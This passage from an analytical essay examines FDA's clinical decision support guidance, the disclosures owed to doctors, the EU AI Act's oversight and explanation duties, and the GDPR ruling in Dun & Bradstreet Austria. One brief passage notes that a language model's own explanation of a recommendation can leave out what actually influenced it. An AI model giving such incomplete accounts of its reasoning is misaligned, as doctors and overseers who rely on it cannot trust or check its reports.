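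FDA also moved most of its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency removed the discussion. FDA did drop the sentence that compared a single output with a list. It still holds that a single output fails the third criterion, but no longer gives its main reason for thinking so.

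### What "clinically appropriate" might mean

FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as both Arnold & Porter and Danzis and Dworkin point out, but one of its examples suggests what the term means. In that example, a program that suggests diagnoses may present only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

An improbable diagnosis can still be worth considering. Suppose the leading diagnosis has a probability of 97% and a more dangerous one has 3%. If missing the dangerous one would cause 100 points of harm and testing for it would cause 1 point, skipping the test causes 3 points of harm on average (0.03 × 100). The doctor should order the test, but she may not think of it if the screen shows only the leading diagnosis. FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable", so a developer could argue that 3% qualifies.

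Other examples suggest that FDA interprets its phrase loosely. Some patients with chronic back pain could reasonably choose either conservative treatment or a referral to a surgeon, depending on how they feel about an operation. Another program on FDA's list recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences, so more than one plan could presumably be appropriate for the same patient. Choosing an antibiotic often leaves room for judgment too, as MYCIN's comparison of two prescriptions showed.

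The risk score fits the phrase even less well, because the program doesn't choose between options. Faruq and Deoras describe the policy as covering programs with "one clinically appropriate output", which fits a score better. But that wording also makes the exception much wider, since developers could claim this of almost any program.

Before the doctor sees the screen, the developer has decided whether only one option is appropriate. If the software shows only one, the doctor can check that decision only by thinking of alternatives herself, and automation bias makes her less likely to do so.

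### What the developer should disclose

To satisfy the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers tell the doctor:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which information it needs as input, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- the general method behind the recommendations, such as a combined analysis of clinical studies, a panel of experts or machine learning
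- which data the developer relied on, so that she can judge whether they represent her patients
- how the software did in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its accuracy varies or nobody has tested it
- what is known and unknown about the patient in front of her, such as a missing or unexpected test result

This guidance is not binding, so developers may use another approach if it also enables independent review. To avoid overloading the doctor, FDA also asks developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first and make further detail available.

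In 2022, FDA asked for a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now asks for the general approach, which "could include, for example, the logic or methods". Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the change. It may be worse for doctors, because a company could describe its general approach as "we used machine learning and clinical guidelines" without explaining to a doctor why the software recommends one drug over others for her patient. FDA does add that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient would help her.

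A list of options does not by itself satisfy the fourth criterion. One of FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression using clinical study results. It fails the criterion because it doesn't provide the full reports of those studies, identify the ones that best match the patient, or show other considerations such as warnings and contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment in certain patients).

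None of the explanations in the antidepressant experiment would have met this standard. Meeting it would have made them more useful, since a warning about high blood pressure beside venlafaxine's name could have exposed one of the mistakes.

### Whether a language model could qualify

FDA doesn't exclude language models. Arnold & Porter conclude that the test is whether the professional can understand the basis for a recommendation, regardless of the technique that produced it. Danzis and Dworkin are less sure how well the rule fits advanced AI, because FDA emphasises "well-understood and accepted sources" and does not directly address medical chatbots.

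Some of the disclosures would be fairly easy to make. A developer could state the software's purpose, list the records the model read, flag a missing test result and publish the results of clinical studies. Describing the training data is harder. A general language model has learned from an enormous amount of text of very mixed quality, and a doctor could not tell from any summary of that text whether the text represents her patients. She would learn more from tests of the model on similar patients.

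The requirement to explain the basis for the recommendation is the most difficult, because "basis" can mean either the evidence that supports the recommendation or whatever led the software to make it. FDA's examples include both. The agency wants the depression program to identify the most relevant studies, and it faults a breast cancer screening program because the doctor can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

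A language model can support a drug recommendation by quoting a guideline, and ordinary software can confirm that the quotation is genuine. The doctor can then read the guideline and decide whether it applies to her patient, which seems to be what Congress wanted. She would still need to know whether the same guideline, or a newer one, favours another drug that the model didn't mention.

If FDA required a faithful account of what influenced the choice, a language model's own explanation would probably not be enough, because it can omit some of those influences. A developer could provide stronger evidence by rerunning the model with one fact changed, such as the patient's kidney function, and showing the result.

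A program with a narrow purpose and a fixed set of accepted sources could therefore plausibly meet the fourth criterion, but a chatbot that answers any medical question from its training probably could not. Whether software is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose may not be a device, even if many doctors use it to choose treatments.

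### Duties towards the person who decides in Europe

The European Union's 2024 AI Act does not let companies avoid regulation by making recommendations easy to review. Two of its many requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk concern the people who use or oversee those systems.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks. Where applicable, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people and what information it can provide to help explain its output.

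Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, especially when the system gives recommendations to people who make decisions. FDA's 2022 approach tried to counter the same bias by changing what appears on the screen. Article 14 leaves the method to the provider, who may do no more than add a warning that the advice could be wrong.

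Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. Software that ranks suppliers appears to belong to neither group, so these articles would not help the buyer even in 2028.

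### Duties towards the person affected

A patient or loan applicant has different questions from the doctor or loan officer. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it. The right applies when the organisation used the output of a system on the annex's list of high-risk uses, except for one category, and the decision significantly affected the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not most software that recommends treatments.

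It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 now. The article is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties, and its original starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which seem to have been postponed, so it may not be usable before December 2027.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

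The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the personal data. The explanation has to be understandable, so a complicated formula would not be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have led to a different result, could be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

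The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a company can't just give a convincing story about how credit checks usually work. However, the right belongs to the person whose data the company processed, and it covers only decisions that are essentially automatic. A doctor who weighs a recommendation before deciding for herself can't use this right to question the software, and her patient usually can't either.

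### No duty to show the rejected options

None of these texts explicitly requires software to show the options it rejected. FDA came closest in 2022, but a list of acceptable options can leave out every option the software rejected. For example, if the software rejected supplier C, the list could include only suppliers A and B.

The European texts are no more specific. Articles 13 and 14 don't mention alternatives, though somebody could argue that a person can't properly interpret a recommendation without knowing them. The counterfactual explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns changes to the customer's data, not other choices the company could have made. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan of €10,000 but would have approved €6,000. The applicant and the loan officer would both want to know this, but the bank could explain the role of income and debt in the refusal without mentioning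 the smaller loan.

The best legal argument for showing rejected options comes from FDA's exception, which allows software to recommend a single drug when no other is appropriate. The absence of other appropriate drugs is then part of the basis for the recommendation, and a doctor can't independently review that basis unless she knows which drugs the developer or the software ruled out and why. FDA has not drawn this conclusion, but it could do so without a change to the statute.

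Developers could reply that dozens of drugs are unsuitable for any given patient and that listing them all would cause the overload FDA warns against. To avoid this, the software could list only those that the guideline for the condition mentions, with a short reason for each, such as "not amoxicillin: penicillin allergy". The doctor could enter any other drug she had in mind, as she could with MYCIN.
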